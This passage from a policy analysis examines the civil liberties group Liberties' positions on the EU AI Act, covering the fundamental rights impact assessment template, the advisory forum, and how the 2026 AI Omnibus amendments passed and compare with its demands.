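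Article 27 also instructs the Commission's AI Office to write a template for the assessment. In July 2025, Liberties warned that without a demanding template, Article 27 could become "symbolic rather than enforceable". It asked for open-ended questions in place of a checklist. Several of its proposals went beyond what Article 27 requires:

| Liberties' proposal, July 2025 | What the Act requires |
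|---|---|
| Justify using the system at all, as necessary and proportionate | No such justification |
| Record efforts to involve affected people and experts, and whose views are missing | No consultation |
| Publish the assessment and give reasons for withholding any part | A public summary from public authorities, but not from the police or migration authorities |
| Explain how the deployer adapted any analysis borrowed from the provider | Permission to rely on earlier assessments in similar cases |
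| Plan for monitoring, redress and stopping the system if risks become unacceptable | Measures for when harm occurs, including complaint arrangements, and updates when the facts change |

The Commission had asked how deployers could avoid duplicating the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. Liberties replied that a DPIA mainly concerns privacy and related discrimination, while a FRIA also covers rights such as dignity, free expression and social protection. It wanted the two assessments to be separate documents, partly because organisations already had their own DPIA forms and partly because it was unclear whether data protection authorities would supervise FRIAs.

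Liberties was right that the two assessments cover different people. When software wrongly stops a parent's benefits, the children suffer even if the system holds no data about them. A FRIA should identify them as an affected group, whereas a DPIA concentrates on the people whose data the system uses. But Liberties understated what a DPIA offers. Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to assess whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate and, where appropriate, to seek the views of the people concerned. Liberties wanted both in the FRIA, but Article 27 includes neither. Substituting a DPIA for a FRIA would mean assessing a narrower range of rights, but an organisation that does only the minimum under Article 27 may examine its reasons for using the system less closely than it would in a DPIA.

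The AI Office published its draft FRIA template on 16 November 2026, with a notice explaining who must do a FRIA and when. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to them. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027, a date that reflects the delay in the AI Omnibus. They will be able to fill in the final template through an online tool.

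Liberties had asked for an open process that included civil society, and the two-month consultation partly meets that request. The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems, but it did not extend the invitation to people affected by those systems. The emphasis on simple compliance is in tension with Liberties' wish for a thorough assessment. Because the draft follows Article 27(1), it has no separate sections for necessity, proportionality or consultation. The AI Office could still prompt deployers to consider them, but a template cannot create legal duties that are not in the Act.

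### Complaints and the advisory forum

Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Day and colleagues objected that the authority does not have to respond and need only take the complaint into account in its investigations. The Act requires authorities to have procedures for handling complaints, but unlike the GDPR, it does not give complainants the right to take an inactive authority to court. Liberties had asked for such a right in 2021.

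They also objected that organisations can represent victims only where consumer rights are at stake. An organisation could act for people harmed by a credit-scoring system, but not for protesters whom the police had identified with facial recognition. The criticism is fair, but it leaves out Article 85, which lets "any natural or legal person" complain, so an organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can do so in its own name. Protesters can also ask a non-profit organisation to represent them under the EU's data protection rules for the police. Neither route lets an organisation bring a collective case under the Act on the protesters' behalf.

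Civil society depends mainly on the advisory forum to influence how the Commission applies the Act. Article 67 created the forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives. The forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, and that the Commission must consult it when requesting technical standards. The forum writes opinions when the Commission or the Board requests them, but neither has to follow them.

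The Commission took a long time to set up the Advisory Forum. On 29 April 2026, Liberties signed a letter about the delay, published by ECNL (2026). According to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), 35 organisations and researchers signed the letter, which asked for a clear timetable and process. The Commission announced the members on 1 June, nine months after applications closed. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) pointed out that the forum had by then missed the chance to advise on the AI Omnibus.

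The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Members serve for two years and can renew once. The Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations have permanent seats.

ECNL counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits and concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups promoting rights and the public interest. The figure is rough because trade associations can also be non-profits, which would make the true share smaller, while academics count towards the non-commercial side without belonging to campaign groups. It therefore does not prove that the Commission broke the rule on balance, but it shows that rights organisations will find it hard to win a vote without allies.

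Karolina Iwańska of ECNL, who co-wrote *Packed with Loopholes*, has a seat. ECNL is Liberties' partner, not a member of its network. Neither ECNL's article nor the Commission's announcements name Liberties or any of its member organisations as having a seat. The Commission keeps the full list in its register of expert groups.

At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members, and an executive from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents the commercial ones. The AI Office offered members a choice between AI companions and AI agents as a discussion topic. The Commission's account does not mention the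 FRIA template, which the AI Office published the same day.

Day and colleagues called for a European civil dialogue agreement, with clear rules on how EU institutions should hear from civil society while drafting laws and policies. Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union already requires an "open, transparent and regular dialogue" with civil society, but they argued that no legal framework put this into practice. They also complained that business lobbyists, police and security services had much more influence over the AI Act than rights groups did, but offered no figures to support this.

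Day and colleagues said that rights groups had little opportunity to contribute, particularly in the Council and the trilogue. To fix this, an agreement would need to cover the Council and the trilogue as well as the Commission.

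## Why did Liberties defend the law against the AI Omnibus?

Liberties defended the AI Act because it thought the Act's protections were already weak and did not want them weakened further. In April 2024 it had said that the Act failed to protect civic space and the rule of law. By October 2025 the Commission was preparing the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments intended to make the Act easier and cheaper to follow. In its submission that month, Liberties repeated that the Act should have banned facial recognition in public places without exceptions. But it also called the Act "one of the most significant pieces of EU legislation" on AI and wanted its "modest protections" to stay intact.

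Liberties' defence of the law was consistent with its earlier criticism. In 2024 it had complained that providers could exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules and that fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) required too little. By 2025 it feared that lawmakers would widen the exemption and weaken or abolish FRIAs, which would have made both faults worse.

Liberties did not expect the politicians then in power to use the reopening of the Act to repair it. In *The AI Omnibus*, Liberties' response to the final vote, Naranjo (2026) wrote that the majorities in Parliament had changed since the Act was adopted and that pro-industry policymakers would accept any demand for "flexibility".

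Liberties later described the compromise as balanced, which is harder to reconcile with its 2024 verdict than defending the law was. In March 2026, it answered a consultation for the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of how the EU's digital laws work together. It credited lawmakers with "a careful balance" between fundamental rights and the single market. Two years earlier, it had accused them of putting industry, the police and the security services first.

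### The October 2025 submission

Liberties' first demand was that the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026, as planned. Some business groups wanted to delay them, or "stop the clock", but Liberties warned that companies would use the extra time to sell systems that nobody had checked against the Act's standards.

Liberties also opposed any widening of the high-risk exemption. It argued that tools that rank, recommend or score could escape oversight if lawmakers weakened the test of whether a system materially influences a decision. However, the rule on profiling already keeps most tools that score individuals out of the exemption, so the danger was greater for tools that only summarise case files.

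Liberties wanted deployers to keep sending the results of their FRIAs to the authorities, a duty that the German digital industry association Bitkom wanted to remove. It also opposed any delay to the transparency rules in Article 50, which require labels on deepfakes and require deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. According to Liberties, the technology trade association ITI wanted to "streamline" these reports with the GDPR's data breach notices. Liberties wanted providers to inform every relevant authority themselves, rather than rely on authorities to inform each other. The two kinds of report can concern very different events, since a medical system can give a wrong diagnosis without leaking any data. But where one incident falls under both laws, a single form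 sent to both authorities would save work and still ensure that each hears directly from the provider.

### The case for delay and simplification

The Commission mainly argued that the tools for complying were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for instance, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write. A provider that follows a published standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the provider must work out what to test and how, and may have to redo the work later. Many governments had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to these delays.

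Liberties' submission reports that Bitkom asked for a 24-month pause and that BusinessEurope, a federation of national employers' organisations, complained of overlap between FRIAs and the GDPR's DPIAs. A bank that scores customers' creditworthiness might indeed have to describe the same system and many of the same risks in both assessments.

The Commission also justified its proposals on grounds of competitiveness. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces this argument to Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy, in which he warned that excessive regulation could put European companies at a disadvantage to those elsewhere. The Commission estimated that its proposals would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half would come from ending companies' duty to train their staff in AI, and between €68 million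 and €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules. These figures do not measure how the delay might affect people harmed by a faulty system.

Liberties answered that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. Its evidence for this was weak. It cited research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on companies' influence over the standards, but that research does not show that companies caused the delay. *Digital Omnibus*, Liberties' first reaction to the proposal, made the better point that companies would have known the requirements for two years by August 2026.

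In the Fitness Check submission, Liberties argued that the EU's real problem was poor enforcement. It cited a finding by the privacy group noyb that only about 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities end in a fine. It also listed obstacles to enforcing the AI Act that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe had identified, including understaffed authorities, expensive lawsuits and people's difficulty in finding out that an AI system was involved. Liberties urged the EU to follow the principle "fix processes, do not lower standards" by giving authorities more money, improving cooperation between countries and issuing clearer guidance. It added that changing the rules would penalise companies that had already prepared for them.

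The figure from noyb concerns a different law, and not every complaint deserves a fine. The staff shortage also supports the Commission's case, because rules that nobody is ready to enforce offer limited protection. The Commission had good reason to postpone the technical requirements for providers, but less reason to postpone FRIAs, since a welfare office does not need a technical standard to work out which applicants a system might harm.

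### How the Omnibus became law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that they disagreed over Annex I, the list of product-safety laws that determines which products containing AI fall under the high-risk rules. They reached a deal on 7 May.

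Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

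| Subject | Commission's proposal | Liberties' position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk deadlines | Start after standards or other aids are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products | No delay | Fixed start on those two dates |
| Registration of exempted systems | Abolish it | Keep it | Kept, with less information |
| FRIA and DPIA | Not among the main changes | Keep them separate | Deployers may refer to the DPIA or copy relevant parts into the FRIA |
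| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Allow its use for all AI systems, with safeguards | Opposed the extension | Allowed for all AI systems, where strictly necessary |
| AI literacy | Replace companies' duty with promotion by the Commission and governments | Keep the duty | A weaker duty on companies |
| Machinery | No change to the machinery law | Keep machinery under the Act's high-risk rules | Moved to the machinery law |
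| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Extra time until 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market | No delay | Extra time until 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibitions | None | Did not mention them when responding to the deal or the vote | Bans on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material |

Simon had objected in *The Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's movable deadlines would create more uncertainty for companies. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, also wanted fixed dates, which Parliament and the Council chose.

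For stand-alone systems the delay is 16 months, but its effects can last much longer. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling that version without meeting the requirements. The 2024 text contained a similar exception for older systems, but the Omnibus extends it to products launched during the extra 16 months. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine organisations that did not include Liberties, warned that this gives companies a reason to rush products to market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

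The Commission's least defensible proposal was to abolish registration. Liberties called the high-risk exemption "a terrible loophole" and registration the bare minimum that campaigners had won in return. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed abolishing it, and both Parliament and the Council restored it. In *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, Naranjo and Day (2026) called its restoration the deal's "only good news".

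A provider no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where it sells the system. A journalist could still learn that the maker of a welfare tool considers its task "preparatory", but not why, or which countries' welfare offices might be using it. These requirements disappeared because two items were deleted from Annex VIII, which sets out what the register must contain. Naranjo attributed the loss of public information to Article 11(1), but that article concerns technical documents for authorities and assessors.

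The new text lets deployers cross-reference their FRIAs and DPIAs, but only where the DPIA already meets part of the FRIA duty. Naranjo also wrote, incorrectly, that it requires them to do so. The 2024 text already provided for a FRIA to complement an existing DPIA, so the legal change is small. But a deployer could still cite a DPIA and neglect rights other than privacy, and the authorities would have to read the FRIA closely to notice.

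The rule on sensitive data brings two of Liberties' aims, privacy and equal treatment, into conflict. To find out whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority, a company may need to know the applicants' ethnicity. The 2024 Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias. The Omnibus extends this to deployers and to all other AI systems, provided that no other data would work, outsiders have no access and the company deletes the data afterwards. Naranjo and Day counted the extension as a loss but did not explain how companies should otherwise find the bias. EDRi warned more specifically that systems outside the high-risk category face little oversight under the Act, so misuse of the data could go unnoticed.

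On AI literacy, companies must now "take measures to support" their employees' knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Naranjo and Day said this change eroded human oversight. The separate duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains, although it too will start later. Because companies still have some duty, they will presumably save less than the Commission estimated.

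Machinery caused the hardest dispute. EDRi described heavy pressure from industry and the German government, and Naranjo called the result a loophole. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the final adoption, says that the Commission can add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery law. The regulation actually requires the Commission to do so, with effect by 2 August 2028, and to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. This should prevent a large gap in safety, but EDRi was concerned that machinery law does not deal with problems such as bias or the surveillance of workers. Annex III separately covers software that monitors or evaluates workers, so such software should remain high-risk in a factory, though the boundary may be difficult to draw.

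The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems made to produce the forbidden images, and systems that foreseeably produce them because the provider did not install adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. EDRi feared that vague wording would lead companies to block lawful material too. When Liberties discussed deepfakes in general in 2021, it preferred stricter duties over a ban.

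Simon had warned that delaying the labelling rules could let an unlabelled fake video of a candidate swing an election. But the Omnibus postpones only the provider's duty to add machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market. The rule that anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it took effect in August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus also keeps incident reporting separate from the GDPR, as Liberties had asked. Providers supervised by the Commission's AI Office will report incidents to that office, which must inform the national authority.

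### The dispute over the procedure

Liberties objected to how the EU made these changes as well as to their content. The Commission collected evidence from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and published its proposal five weeks later. Liberties said this suggested "a box-ticking exercise", since officials had little time to consider the replies. Parliament approved the final text within seven months of the proposal, whereas the original Act had taken almost three years. Naranjo called the process "a defeat for the rule of law", partly because lawmakers were changing rules that had not yet taken effect.

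The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". Instead, it published a working document with cost estimates, and it could cite several earlier consultations, some aimed at smaller companies.

This answer is unconvincing for much of the package. Abolishing a public register is a political choice about how much outsiders may know. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidelines require an impact assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options, and she describes the consultations as "quite brief". But Liberties' talk of a defeat for the rule of law goes too far, because an elected Parliament and the member states' governments debated the proposal and rewrote parts of it.

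The August 2026 deadline gave lawmakers a reason to change the dates quickly. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in Parliament's press release on the vote that the Omnibus was about "establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines". But lawmakers could have changed the dates in a separate, short law and taken longer over registration, sensitive data and machinery. They could also have taken longer over the new prohibitions. EDRi pointed out that the Act already provides for a yearly review of its list of banned practices, which would have left time to consult the people affected.

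The Omnibus also dissatisfied critics who considered the AI Act too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus had mostly provided more time, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real".
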